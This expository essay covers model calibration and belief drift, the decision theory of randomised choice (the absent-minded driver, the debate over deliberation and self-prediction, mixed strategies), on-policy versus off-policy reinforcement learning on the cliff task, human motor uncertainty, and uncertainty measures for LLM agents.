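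He, Shirado and colleagues (*Martingale Score*, 2025) looked for such drift in six models that reasoned about forecasts, contested opinions and reviews of scientific papers. GPT-4o rated how strongly each step of the reasoning expressed a belief. In 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, the higher a belief started, the more it tended to rise. The effect per step was small, and larger for opinions than for forecasts. Because the ratings are based on wording, a model that words its opening cautiously and its conclusion firmly would produce the same pattern without becoming more confident. But forecasts were worse where the drift was stronger, so at least some of the drift is probably a real fault.

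### Does training on its own outputs cure a model?

Douglas and colleagues argue that retraining a model on its own output can make it better at predicting whether its guesses will work, provided that the training includes what happened as a result. They tested this with a padlock that had 15 switches. Ten positions of the code were the same in every game and five changed. A small model learned from experts who always knew the whole code, so it predicted that the lock would open after its own guesses at the five that changed. The researchers then retrained it on its own games, with the failures marked. The gap between its predictions and the lock's real behavior, measured by KL divergence, fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but its success rate hardly changed, rising from 16.3% to 17.1%.

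Without real outcomes, the same training could have no effect. Suppose the prize-or-frog model writes out imaginary games, including what is in the box. Every game would end with a prize, so learning from them would leave the model as certain as before. Ortega and colleagues warn that if text written by models ends up in later training data, it could confirm the models' delusions in this way.

Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers does supply real outcomes. Developers use it to train the "thinking" mode of Qwen3 models. When Sinha and colleagues ran the models in this mode, the models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of only errors as after a correct one. Tsui likewise found little or no gap in reasoning models. But training need not use the model's own outputs, since Tsui reduced the gap in Llama 3.1 8B by 76% with 5,306 examples of reasoning that other models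 had written.

Sinha and colleagues give two possible explanations for their result. Reinforcement learning may train a model to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation. Or the models may have ignored their old answers, since their reasoning did not refer back to them. Deleting the history also helped models that didn't reason first.

The cure seems incomplete. In all nine of its set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, DeepSeek R1, which also went through reinforcement learning, showed the drift that He and colleagues describe. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, tended to stick to visible answers in Kumaran and colleagues' test. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

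### When an output is evidence after all

The independence result assumes an agent that has already worked out everything its information implies, which no real agent has done. For example, arithmetic settles whether 9,991 is prime, but an agent may still assign that a probability of 50%. Suppose it samples a line of reasoning that happens to try 97 and finds that 97 × 103 = 9,991. It should then be almost certain that the number is not prime. The evidence is the multiplication, which the agent can check, and the random seed only determined which divisor it tried. If the agent had sampled just the words "not prime", it would have had no reason to change its mind.

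Language models need to write out such steps because the network can do only a limited amount of computation per token. When Zhang and colleagues told their models to think step by step, errors fell to zero on one set of questions and to 10% or less on the prime number questions. In Sinha and colleagues' tests, DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than about six numbers in one turn without reasoning, while GPT-5 managed 2,176 with reasoning. An output can also serve as memory. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models kept an accurate count when they wrote it down at every step, so that they only had to read it back and add 1.

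A step that an agent has written down can still be wrong. In about 95% of the cases where GPT-4 got an answer wrong after thinking step by step, its reasoning contained a false claim that it could reject when considering the claim separately. The survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (2024) concludes that self-correction works on tasks where reliable outside feedback is available. Running a program would provide such feedback, but rereading the same text might not.

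An agent may also have poor access to its own knowledge, in which case it can learn about itself from its answers. Suppose it considers it equally likely that its policy gives A a probability of 0.9 or 0.5, and that the policy is well calibrated, so whichever number is correct is also the chance that A is true. Before answering, its credence in A should be 0.70. If it then answers A, the probability that it has the 0.9 policy rises to 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64, and its credence in A should rise to 0.76. If it answers B, its credence in A should fall to 0.57. Weighted by the probability of each answer, these credences average 0.70, so the martingale property holds.

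People may do something like this. Kumaran and colleagues cite a theory that we use our own choices as stand-ins for the evidence behind them when we judge whether we were right. But that doesn't justify Gemma's overconfidence. The model's confidence was almost exactly right when its answer was hidden, so seeing the answer gave it no further evidence.

Other people usually lack the agent's information, so its output can be evidence for them. An onlooker who sees the expert open box 1 should be certain that the prize is there, and P(θ | a) is then the correct formula. Seeing the model pick a box at random should not change the onlooker's beliefs. Most real cases are in between. Suppose a listener has no idea whether A or B is true and asks the agent that is 70% sure. That agent is right 58% of the time at temperature 1, so when it says A, the listener's credence in A should rise from 0.50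 to 0.58. Under greedy decoding it should rise to 0.70, so sampling makes the answer weaker evidence for the listener without changing what the agent knows.

The listener can be the same agent at a later time. Suppose an agent reads a document, writes a note about it, and loses the document when the conversation ends. If it finds the note in a new session, it has less information than when it wrote the note, and should treat the note as testimony from a source that may have been guessing. But if the document is still available, the agent already has everything the note was based on, so the note can save it work but isn't additional evidence.

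## How does decision theory treat an agent that randomises?

A random draw gives an agent no evidence about the world. According to a standard argument in decision theory, the study of how agents should choose, randomising doesn't help the agent choose either. The argument has exceptions, and the most interesting involve agents that forget, because their own randomness can affect what they should believe about the world.

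### Why a mixture can't beat its best part

In the standard theory, an agent should maximize expected utility. For each option, it multiplies the value of every possible outcome by its credence in that outcome, adds up the results, and then picks the option with the highest total. If it instead picks option A with probability q and option B otherwise, the value of this mixture is

q × EU(A) + (1 − q) × EU(B)

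where EU stands for expected utility. This is a weighted average, so it can't be higher than the better of the two.

Icard (2019), in *Why Be Random?*, considers a driver approaching a stop sign at an empty intersection. Stopping wastes time and fuel, but a police officer may be watching. If stopping lowers the driver's utility by 1, a ticket lowers it by 20, and the chance of an officer is 10%, then driving through lowers it by 2 on average, so the driver should stop. Tossing a fair coin to decide would lower it by 1.5 on average, because half the time the driver would drive through. Icard quotes the economist Robert Aumann, who found it "difficult to accept" that serious people would make important decisions this way.

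If two options are equally good, the agent may toss a coin or simply pick one. Game theorists call choosing at random with fixed probabilities a "mixed strategy". Zollman (2020), in *On the normative status of mixed strategies*, describes choosing a mixed strategy as choosing to be less certain about one's own action than one could be. Under the standard theory, this added uncertainty has no benefit.

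The argument assumes that the world doesn't react to how the agent chooses. If an opponent at rock-paper-scissors learns your probabilities before playing, you should play each move with equal probability. In a puzzle called Death in Damascus, an oracle predicts whether a traveler will go to Damascus or Aleppo and sends Death to wait there. If the oracle can foresee that the traveler will toss a coin but not how it will land, the coin raises the chance of survival from zero to one half. Zollman points out that the traveler's own uncertainty doesn't contribute to this improvement. A traveler who could go to Aleppo for certain without the oracle foreseeing it would be at least as happy to do that.

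Some less standard theories do recommend randomising. Suppose an agent must say whether a flight will be late, scores 1 point if it is right, and knows only that the probability of a delay is between 0.2 and 0.7. Some theorists would tell it to pick the option with the highest worst-case expected score. That score is 0.2 for "late" and 0.3 for "on time", but tossing a fair coin to choose between them has an expected score of 0.5 whatever the true probability is. If the coin selects "late", the agent faces a worst case of 0.2 again and would prefer to say "on time", although it has learned nothing about the flight. It would therefore rather not find out which answer it is about to give. Zollman finds versions of this problem in most theories that favour random choice.

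### Limited time and limited memory

Icard defends two reasons to randomize that even a believer in expected utility should accept. One is that the agent may have to act before it has finished thinking, and the best option it has found so far may be to randomize. A football player taking a penalty kick could in principle study the goalkeeper's habits and work out the better side. With only a second left, the player may have no better plan than choosing a side at random, which guarantees an even chance of fooling the goalkeeper.

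Randomness can look like a substitute for thought, and the physicist E. T. Jaynes believed that it always is. He held that for any randomized method, there is a better one that uses no randomness but requires more thought. Similarly, most computer scientists now believe that if a randomized algorithm can solve a problem in a feasible time, a deterministic one can too.

The other reason to randomise is limited memory, which applies even to an agent that thinks perfectly. Suppose an agent watches flips of a coin that is equally likely to be one of two types. Type 1 lands heads 99% of the time and type 2 lands heads 90%. After each flip, the agent guesses the type, but it can remember only its current guess.

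Without randomness, the best the agent can do is guess type 1 until it sees tails, and then guess type 2 forever. But even a type 1 coin eventually lands tails, so in the long run the agent guesses type 2 whichever coin it has. It would do better to return to type 1 with a probability of about 0.03 each time it sees heads, because it then recovers from early mistakes.

| Flips seen | Right without randomness | Right with random returns |
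|---|---|---|
| 100 | 68% | 77% |
| 200 | 57% | 77% |
| 500 | 50% | 77% |

No mixture of fixed rules with the same memory could do this. The agent has to keep making random draws as it goes. If it tossed a coin only once, at the start, to choose a fixed rule, the averaging argument would apply, and after 500 flips it would still be right about half the time.

The agent's random returns don't depend on which coin it has, but they affect how strong the evidence from its memory is. After 500 flips, an agent that makes random returns and guesses type 2 should be about 77% sure that it is right. An agent that never returns should be only about 50% sure of the same guess about the same coin. So the agent needs to know how random its own rule is to have the right credence about the world.

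In another of Icard's examples, a driver meets 35 stop signs, and the wear on the car compounds, so that K stops cost 1.1^K units in total. There is a 10% chance of an officer at each sign, and a ticket again costs 20. The best plan is to stop 32 times and drive through three times, which costs about 27.1 units on average, but the driver must keep count. A driver with no memory of earlier signs could always stop, which costs 28.1 units, or never stop, which costs 71 on average. Driving through each sign with a probability of 0.1 also requires no memory and costs 27.4 on average, nearly as little as the best plan.

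Pigeons may do something similar. In an experiment that Icard describes, pigeons pecked a left or a right key and got more food the more evenly they produced all possible sequences of a given length. For single pecks they learned to alternate, and for pairs they learned to repeat left, left, right, right. For sequences of three, the shortest perfect pattern is eight pecks long. No pigeon found it, but almost all of them eventually pecked in a way that statistical tests couldn't distinguish from coin tossing. The pattern may have been too long to remember or just too hard to find.

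### The absent-minded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the best-known puzzle about randomness and memory in 1997. A driver on the way home passes two junctions that look exactly alike. Turning off at the first leads nowhere and is worth 0, turning off at the second leads home and is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. The driver is absent-minded, so when he reaches a junction, he can't remember whether he has already passed one.

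He can't plan to turn off at the second junction, because he would have to tell the two apart. If he always turns off, he gets 0, and if he always continues, he gets 1. But he could also carry a randomizing device and continue with probability p at each junction. He then gets home with probability p(1 − p) and drives past both junctions with probability p², so the plan is worth

4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

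The random plan's expected value is greatest at p = 2/3, where it is 4/3. The averaging argument fails because this value isn't a weighted average of the values of the two fixed plans, which would be only 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 0 = 2/3. As Zollman notes, the random plan allows an outcome, getting home, that neither fixed plan can reach.

The driver also has to make a separate draw at each junction. If he tossed one coin in the office and used the result at both junctions, he would again turn off at every junction or at none.

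Suppose he arrives at a junction and has to judge how likely it is to be the first. Over 300 trips with p = 2/3, he would reach the first junction 300 times and the second about 200 times, so 60% of his arrivals would be at the first. For any p, the probability is usually given as 1/(1 + p).

| Probability of continuing | Value of the plan | Credence that this is the first junction |
|---|---|---|
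| 1/3 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| 1/2 | 1.25 | 0.67 |
| 2/3 | 1.33 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The driver's position on the road is a fact about the world, and his credence about it depends on how he randomizes. This doesn't contradict the proof that an agent's own draw carries no information, because that proof assumed that the draw doesn't cause what the question is about. Here an earlier draw did affect his position, since he can be at the second junction only if he drew "continue" at the first. He has forgotten that draw, but he knows its probability and should use it. The draw he is about to make has the same probability of coming out "continue" at both junctions, so whatever he draws, he should still be 60% sure that he is at the first.

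### Deciding again at the junction

Piccione and Rubinstein noticed that the driver may want to change his plan on the way. Suppose he stops at a junction, 60% sure that it is the first, and works out which p would be best from here on. If he is at the first junction, a plan to continue with probability p is worth 4p − 3p². If he is at the second, it is worth 4(1 − p) + p, or 4 − 3p. On average it is worth

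0.6(4p − 3p²) + 0.4(4 − 3p) = 1.6 + 1.2p − 1.8p²

This is greatest at p = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 at his original p = 2/3. So he seems to have a reason to change to 1/3, even though he knew all along that he would reach a junction. Changing would also be a mistake, because a driver who always switched to 1/3 would average 1 per trip, no better than one who never turned off.

Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (1997) that the driver can't choose p for both junctions while standing at one of them. If he is at the first, he will have forgotten his new decision by the time he reaches the second. If he is at the second, he has already made his choice at the first. He should therefore take his behavior at the other junction as given, at p = 2/3, and decide only what to do at this one.

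If he continues from the first junction, he will reach the second and there get 4 with probability 1/3 or 1 with probability 2/3, which is worth 2. If he continues from the second, he gets 1. So the two choices he has now are worth

- continue: 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6
- turn off: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6

Exiting and continuing have equal expected payoffs, so the driver has no reason to abandon the plan. The calculation that favored 1/3 was wrong because it changed p, the probability of continuing, at both junctions but kept a credence about which junction he was at that assumed p was 2/3.

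This reply seems right, though it leaves something odd. Since the choices are equally good, he also has no reason at the junction to use his randomizing device instead of turning off. But if he turned off for that reason, he would do so at the first junction every time and get nothing. The rule of randomizing is worth having, but he can see its advantage only when he thinks about both junctions together.

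Zollman works through a version in which getting home is worth 3, so the best plan is to continue with probability 3/4. From the office, this plan is worth 9/8. At a junction, it is worth 9/7, because the driver may already have passed the first one. Turning off for certain is also worth 9/7 at that point, so the driver would not do better by turning off, contrary to Zollman's conclusion.

### Can an agent predict a choice that it is still making?

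The driver's credence is about a past draw. Philosophers disagree more about whether an agent can have a credence about what it will do while it is still deciding. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi say that it can't, or at least shouldn't, which Levi summarises as "deliberation crowds out prediction". Hájek argues the opposite in *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. In his example, a diner choosing between red and white wine can be 70% sure that he will order red while he is still making up his mind.

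Spohn's argument starts from the idea that an agent's credence is its fair price for a bet, divided by the prize. Rabinowicz, in *Does Practical Deliberation Crowd Out Self-Prediction?*, reconstructs the argument with numbers much like those below. Suppose the diner prefers white, and would need more than $4 to order red instead. If he is offered a $10 ticket that pays $15 if he orders red, he should buy it and order red, because he makes $5. If the ticket instead costs $4 and pays $6, he would make only $2, so he should refuse it and order white. Both tickets cost two-thirds of the prize, so someone betting on the weather at these prices would buy both or neither, at least for small sums. The diner's choice depends only on whether the profit is more than $4, so his bets don't reveal any credence that he will order red.

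Levi (2007), in *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, uses bets to reach a stronger conclusion. Suppose the diner prefers red, and a ticket pays $1 if he orders it. Since he can both buy the ticket and order red, he makes a sure profit at any price below $1, and at $1 he loses nothing. His fair price is therefore $1, so his credence that he will order red must be 1. But if he is certain that he won't order white, then white is no longer a real option for him. The same would happen in every decision, so only the best options would be available and a theory of rational choice would have nothing to rule out. To avoid this, Levi gives up credences about one's own choices. The diner may have some number in his head for "I will order red", but he should not use it to work out expected values, and Levi thinks it is pointless without that use.

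Rabinowicz objects that buying a ticket isn't the same as deciding to order red. A driver stuck behind a slow truck may be willing to change lanes and accelerate, but not to accelerate without changing lanes. Similarly, the diner may be willing to buy the ticket and order red, but not to pay $1 for the ticket alone if he has any doubt that he will order red. Levi answers that the diner has no such doubt, since he controls both the purchase and the order.

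Rabinowicz concedes that ordinary bets can't measure an agent's credences about its own options, because offering a bet changes what the agent is likely to do. He concludes that credences and bets are less tightly connected than Spohn and Levi assume. An agent can have a credence about its own choice even when a bet can't measure it.

He also suggests a better way to measure the diner's credence. Suppose the diner agrees to a bet on red without knowing whether he will have to buy the ticket or sell it. The bet then gives him no reason to order either wine. If his credence is P, the prize is S and the price is C, buying is worth P × S − C on average, and selling is worth C − P × S. One of these is negative unless P = C/S, so a cautious diner who judges the deal by the worse of the two will accept only when the price matches his credence. The procedure is unlikely to be used in practice, because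 it requires someone who has no idea which side of the bet he will be on.

Spohn also argues that such credences have no use, since the diner will order whichever wine he likes best, however probable he thought that choice was. Rabinowicz replies that they can save effort, because someone who thinks he is very unlikely to choose an unattractive option needn't spend much time considering it. They can also explain why some decisions keep reversing. In Death in Damascus, the traveler who leans toward Aleppo becomes surer that Death is there, which makes Damascus look better. As he shifts toward Damascus, he becomes surer that Death is there instead, so Aleppo looks better again.

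Hájek thinks that an agent can hardly avoid having credences about its own choices. The diner surely thinks he is more likely to order red wine than a shot of petrol. And if someone choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq knows that his wife will worry if and only if he chooses Iraq, then any credence he has that she will worry must also be his credence that he will go there. Levi's view would therefore leave gaps in what he can believe about other people too. Hájek also rejects the step from "I will choose rationally" to "I will order red", because an agent may be certain that it will pick the best option and still need time to work out which one that is.

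The philosopher James Joyce defends beliefs about one's own choices on different grounds. He holds that a decision is a kind of belief that tends to make itself true, so the diner comes to believe that he will order red by deciding to. Joyce also holds that someone who is deliberating may ignore any other evidence about what he is likely to do. If the diner always orders red, a friend may reasonably predict that he will do so again, but the diner can set this record aside when he decides.

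Liu and Price (2019), in *Ramsey and Joyce on Deliberation and Prediction*, argue that Joyce and Levi hardly disagree. Both accept that the diner, while deciding, has some inner state that leans toward red, perhaps to a degree expressible as a number. Joyce counts this state as a belief, and Levi counts it as an intention. If "credence" means whatever guides an agent's bets on matters outside its control, the diner has no credence about his order. If the term can have a broader meaning, he may have one. Liu and Price add that anyone can trivially give the diner such a credence by counting his phone assistant's predictions as part of him.

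In *Heart of DARCness* (2019), Liu and Price also answer Hájek's complaint about gaps. They compare the diner to an airport arrivals board whose flaps are still turning, or to a detective who was 75% sure that the butler did it, then found a new clue and is still thinking it over. It would be misleading to report that the detective is 75% sure, and there isn't yet a new number. Deliberation may be the same sort of pause. The comparison is convincing for a short decision, but less so for one that takes months, because in that time an employer can raise a salary offer and everyone, including the person deciding, can see that the odds have changed.

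### Handing the choice to a coin

Most of this dispute disappears once the agent has handed its choice over to a random device. Suppose the diner asks the waiter to toss a fair coin, bring red for heads and white for tails, and ignore any change of mind. Each side of the debate can agree that the diner can now be 50% sure he will drink red.

The betting argument no longer applies when a coin chooses the wine. The $10 ticket that pays $15 for red is now worth $7.50 on average, and the $4 ticket that pays $6 is worth $3. If he is risk-neutral, he should refuse both, whichever wine he prefers, because buying a ticket can't affect the coin. His fair price again depends on the odds, and is half the prize. Levi explicitly allows an agent that lacks control over which act it will perform to assign probabilities to the acts and bet on them. Rabinowicz would not need his special bet, since ordinary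 bets work when the offer doesn't change the odds.

Hájek uses a coin toss as a counterexample to Levi. If two wines are equally good and a diner uses a fair coin to choose between them, rationality requires him to have a credence of one half in choosing each. But this is a counterexample only if he is still deliberating after he has committed to the coin, and Levi would say that he isn't.

Joyce's permission to ignore the evidence also no longer applies. The diner could set aside his record of ordering red because the order was up to him, but he can't make the coin land heads by deciding that it will. Vavova's *Deliberation and prediction* illustrates the difference with two people who each have a 30% chance of running a marathon, one because she usually gives up on her training and the other because places are allotted by lottery. A bookmaker should offer the same odds on both. But the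 first person would be wrong to treat her weak resolve like a lottery, because training is up to her, whereas the second has no control over whether she gets a place.

In Liu and Price's terms, the diner's arrivals board has stopped turning. He has finished deciding, and only the coin is left.

All of this depends on the coin being binding. Zollman quotes a verse by the poet Piet Hein, who recommends tossing a penny because, while it is in the air, you realise what you are hoping for. A diner who discovers a preference this way may overrule the coin. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that he will insist on red whatever the coin shows, his credence in red should be 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55. He still has to decide whether to insist, so the earlier dispute still applies to that decision.

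A language model that samples its answer is in a similar position once it has computed the probabilities for its next token, because the network has no influence on the draw. In principle, the model could predict the result like any other chance event if it knew the probabilities. But a model that is still reasoning before it answers can change them, so it is more like the diner before he called the waiter. In either case, the credence is about what the next output will be, not whether it is right.

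### Mixed strategies as other players' uncertainty

Game theorists routinely use mixed strategies, which is awkward if a rational agent never has a positive reason to randomize. In matching pennies, Ann and Bob each put down a coin. Ann wins if both show the same side, and Bob wins if they don't. A fixed choice loses if the other player can foresee it. In the only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player could gain by changing alone, both play heads at random half the time. But if Bob does this, Ann wins half the time whatever she does, so she has no reason to randomize too.

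In one solution, the uncertainty that matters is Bob's uncertainty about Ann, and Ann doesn't have to share it. Zollman simplifies a poker game that the mathematicians Richard Bellman and David Blackwell analyzed in 1949, in which both players' cards were hidden. In Zollman's version, each player puts in $1 and gets a card with a number between 0 and 1. One player's card is face up, and the other's is hidden and equally likely to be any number in that range. The player with the hidden card can bet $2. If they do, the opponent can match the bet or give up the pot.

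Suppose the visible card is 0.6. The bettor should always bet with a higher card, and should also bluff with a third of the lower ones, because the opponent then gains nothing on average by either matching the bet or folding. The bettor could use dice to decide when to bluff, but bluffing whenever his card is below 0.2 would work just as well. He would then always know what he was going to do, but because the deal is random and the opponent can't see his card, the opponent would still consider any bet one-third likely to be a bluff.

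In 1973, John Harsanyi extended this idea to games with no cards. He assumed that each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways only that player knows, such as a passing fondness for heads. In Zollman's example, Ann gets a bonus of ε × δ for playing heads in matching pennies. Only Ann knows δ, but Bob knows it is equally likely to be anywhere from −1 to 2. Bob has a separate bonus of the same kind. If ε is 0.1, then in equilibrium Ann plays heads whenever her δ is above about 0.46, and Bob whenever his is above about 0.53. Neither player randomises, and each strictly prefers the move they make, except exactly at the threshold. But Bob should be 51% sure that Ann will play heads, and Ann 49% sure that Bob will. As ε shrinks toward zero, both probabilities approach 50%, as in the original equilibrium.

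Aumann extended the belief reading in 1987 by analysing equilibrium in terms of what rational players believe about one another. In a later paper with Adam Brandenburger, he wrote that "players do not randomize; each player chooses some definite action". On this reading, the probabilities in a mixed strategy are the other players' credences about that action.

This reading conflicts with Levi's view in one respect. Aumann's 1987 argument assumes that all the players start with the same probabilities for every combination of actions, so each player starts with probabilities for their own actions. Levi counts this against Aumann. Rabinowicz otherwise thinks that game theory doesn't need self-prediction, but he admits that he doesn't know whether Aumann's argument would still work without this assumption.

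An outside observer may be unable to tell a player who tosses a coin from one who follows a private whim. Bob could watch Ann play a thousand rounds, see about as many heads as tails, and be right to treat her next move as a coin toss, even though Ann knew every move before she made it.

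## Should an agent plan around its own future randomness?

An agent's random draw gives it no evidence about the world, but the draw can still ruin its plan. The absent-minded driver had to choose one probability of driving on and use it at both junctions. Many agents are in a similar position, because some of their later moves will be random whatever they decide now. Such an agent is uncertain how its plan will turn out, and its own future randomness affects the outcome in the same way as an external hazard, such as an icy road.

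### Walking beside a cliff

A standard textbook task in reinforcement learning shows how much this can matter. An agent moves one square at a time across a grid 12 squares wide and 4 high, from the bottom left corner to the bottom right. The ten squares between those corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each step and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start.

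The shortest path goes up one square, along the edge of the cliff, and down to the goal. It takes 13 steps, while the path along the top row takes 17. An agent that always moved as intended should take the path along the edge.

But this agent is still learning, so it uses epsilon-greedy exploration. On one move in ten, it picks one of the four directions at random. On each square beside the cliff, it therefore steps off with probability 0.1 × 1/4, or 2.5%. Over ten such squares, ignoring detours, the chance of at least one fall is

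1 − 0.975¹⁰ ≈ 0.22

Each fall loses 100 points, so the agent loses about 22 points on average to save 4 steps. (The first move also carries a 2.5% risk on every path, because the square to the right of the start is cliff.) Nothing else in the task is random. The cliff doesn't move, and each move has a fixed result.

### SARSA and Q-learning

The agent starts without a map. It keeps an estimate, Q(S, A), of the total points it will earn from now on if it takes action A in state S, and it corrects the estimate after every move. Two common methods for making this correction differ in one term.

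SARSA: Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + Q(S′, A′) − Q(S, A)]

Q-learning: Q(S, A) ← Q(S, A) + α [R + maxₐ Q(S′, a) − Q(S, A)]

R is the reward for the move (here −1 or −100), S′ is the state the agent reaches, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how far each experience shifts the estimate. In SARSA, A′ is the action that the agent really takes next, even if it picked that action at random. The name comes from the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Q-learning instead uses the value of the best available action, whether or not the agent takes it. (The general formulas also discount later rewards, but this task doesn't.)

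Suppose the agent moves right along the edge and reaches a square five steps from the goal. Its estimates there are −5 for right, −7 for up, −7 for left, and −113 for down, which means a fall and then 13 steps from the start. Q-learning uses the best of these, so it moves its estimate for the previous square toward −1 − 5 = −6. SARSA uses whichever action comes next. The agent goes right with probability 0.925 and in each other direction with probability 0.025, so on average SARSA moves its estimate toward

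−1 + 0.925 × (−5) + 0.025 × (−7 − 7 − 113) = −8.8

The difference accumulates from square to square, until the edge looks like a bad route to SARSA and a good one to Q-learning.

When the two methods run, Q-learning finds the path along the edge, which is the best path for an agent that makes no random moves. SARSA finds a longer path through the upper part of the grid. While both continue to explore, SARSA scores about −25 points per attempt and Q-learning scores about −50, because Q-learning's random moves sometimes take it over the edge. Q-learning's estimate for the start is −13, far above its actual score.

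The textbook chapter *Learning to Act* calls SARSA an on-policy method because it learns the value of the policy the agent is carrying out, including its exploration. Q-learning is off-policy because it learns the value of a policy the agent doesn't yet follow. Both estimates can be correct, since they are for different policies.

SARSA has to learn the effects of the agent's own randomness from experience, which is wasteful because the agent already has the probabilities of its next move. A variant called Expected Sarsa uses those probabilities directly. In the example above, it would move its estimate toward −8.8 every time, whichever move the agent happened to sample next. In tests on the cliff task, Expected Sarsa did better than both other methods. Over the first 100 attempts it did best with α = 1, which replaces each old estimate completely. This is safe only because all the randomness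 came from the agent's policy, and the formula had already averaged over it.

### When the random moves stop

The less the agent explores, the less reason it has to stay away from the edge. The table counts only the first fall and again ignores detours.

| Share of moves made at random | Chance of a fall over ten edge squares | Average penalty (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22% | 22 |
| 1% | 2.5% | 2.5 |
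| 0.5% | 1.2% | 1.2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |

The nearest alternative, walking one row back from the edge, takes 15 steps, two more than the edge route, but a single random move from that row can't cause a fall. The edge route is therefore better only if falls lose it less than 2 points on average, which happens when fewer than about 0.8% of moves are random. If exploration shrinks gradually to zero, SARSA and Q-learning both end up on the edge route and get a return of −13.

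If exploration instead stops suddenly after both agents have trained with 10% random moves, the Q-learning agent immediately earns −13. The SARSA agent keeps to its longer path because it learned to allow for random moves that it no longer makes.

So an agent should plan around its future randomness, whatever the source, if that randomness will still be there when it carries out the plan. If the agent always moved as intended but a gust of wind pushed it toward the cliff on 2.5% of its steps, it should keep the same distance from the edge. The source matters only because someone may be able to switch off the agent's own randomness, but not the wind. An agent built on a language model that accepts only a temperature of 1 can't switch off its randomness either, so the SARSA estimate is the relevant one.

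### Aiming with an unsteady hand

People's actions are also partly random. No one can throw a dart to exactly the same place every time, so a good player has to consider what else the dart might hit.

*Testing Whether Humans Have an Accurate Model of Their Own Motor Uncertainty* (Zhang, Daw and Maloney, 2013) describes an experiment in which Trommershäuser, Maloney and Landy tested whether people plan around the randomness in their own movements. Participants had to touch a screen quickly. A touch inside a green circle earned 100 points, and a touch inside an overlapping red circle lost 100 or 500 points, depending on the condition. A touch in the overlap counted for both. Each circle had a radius of about 9 mm, and their centers were 1, 1.5 or 2 radii apart.

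Suppose the circles are at their closest and a person's touches scatter around the point of aim with a standard deviation of about 4 mm. If the person aims at the center of the green circle, about 91% of touches land in green, but about 41% also land in red. With a penalty of 500, the person loses an average of about 112 points per touch. Aiming 6.5 mm further from the red circle reduces the green hits to about 63% and the red hits to about 4%, so the person gains an average of about 44 points per touch. Someone with a perfectly steady hand would have no reason to move the point of aim away from the center.

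Participants did shift their aim as the penalty and the distance changed, and they earned between 92.0% and 106.9% of what the best possible aim would earn on average. (Anyone can beat an average with some luck.)

That doesn't prove that people know how unsteady they are, because Zhang and colleagues show that someone with a mistaken idea of their own scatter could also score well. They simulated a person who knows how widely their touches scatter but wrongly believes that they fall evenly over a disc, when in fact they cluster around the point of aim. This person would aim less than 1 mm from the best spot on average and earn 97.0% of the maximum.

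Their own experiment tested more directly what people know about their scatter. After training on a touch screen, 18 participants saw pairs of shapes, a rectangle and a circle, and chose the one that would be easier to hit, knowing that they would later try to hit some of their chosen shapes for money. All of them had vertically elongated scatter, typically 1.44 times as tall as it was wide, so a tall rectangle was easier for them to hit than a wide one of the same size. Eight participants seemed to compare only the areas of the shapes. The other ten allowed for their scatter, and most of them judged its size roughly correctly, but all ten underestimated how elongated it was, and eight of them treated it as round.

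People also have trouble when the reward rises steadily up to a limit and then disappears. *Motor planning under temporal uncertainty is suboptimal* gives the example of a ski jumper, who should take off as close to the edge of the ramp as possible without being too late. Ota, Shinya and Kudo (2016), in *Sub-optimality in motor planning is retained throughout 9 days practice*, had people practice a timing task with lopsided rewards over 2,250 trials. Their timing became steadier and their scores rose, but those who took too much or too little risk at the beginning mostly kept the same tendency at the end.

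*Sub-optimality in motor planning is not improved by explicit observation* (Ota, Shinya and colleagues, 2019) tested whether people aim poorly because they can't remember enough of their own attempts to see the scatter. In the experiment, 21 people slid a pen toward a line 30 cm away, earning more points the closer they got, up to 100, but nothing if they went over it. On the second day, about half of them saw a picture of their last 50 endpoints after each block of 50 trials. In the end, the aim of those who saw the picture was off by 0.39 cm on average, against 0.30 cm for those who didn't, a difference that could easily be chance. People also chose poor aim points when the researchers showed them a graph of the scatter and asked them only where to place it. Ota and colleagues conclude that the main difficulty is using the information rather than getting it.

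Wolf, Belopolsky and Lappe (2026), in *The role of feedback for sensorimotor decisions under risk*, write that researchers still disagree about whether people can plan around their own variability. They had 120 people look quickly at a bar. Looking at one half earned points, and looking at the other half lost them. Both rewards and penalties grew toward the middle, and the penalties were twice as large. Some participants were told where their gaze had landed, and others were told how many points they had earned, either after each eye movement or as a summary of the last 30. Those who saw their points after every movement came closest to the best aim.

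This resembles SARSA, which adjusts to the consequences of the agent's random moves without representing their frequency as a number. A person may not need an accurate estimate of their own scatter if they use each result to correct the next attempt. But participants in Ota and colleagues' study still made planning errors after nine days of scored practice, so this kind of learning has limits too.

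Wolf and colleagues couldn't tell from a person's endpoints alone how much of the scatter came from imprecise movement and how much came from the person changing where to aim. Only imprecise movement should make someone aim further from the penalty, since a person can stop changing their aim. Wolf and colleagues therefore calculated a range of best aim points instead of one.

### Adding up entropy over a trajectory

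An AI agent built on a language model works in turns. It writes a message or calls a tool, such as a booking system, gets a reply, and decides what to do next. Researchers call the record of these actions and replies a trajectory. Because each action may be drawn at random, they have tried to measure how uncertain the whole trajectory is.

Oh, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, propose a general definition. They let Aᵢ be the agent's action on turn i and Oᵢ the observation that follows, meaning whatever the user or tool returns. If U stands for entropy, the uncertainty of a trajectory of T turns is

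U(trajectory) = U(start) + Σᵢ [U(Aᵢ | history) + U(Oᵢ | Aᵢ, history)]

where the sum runs over the turns and U(start) covers the task and the user's first request. The entropies add up because the probabilities multiply. If an agent picks one of two actions with equal probability, and the customer then gives one of four equally likely replies, there are eight equally likely histories. That makes 3 bits, of which the agent contributed 1 and the customer 2.

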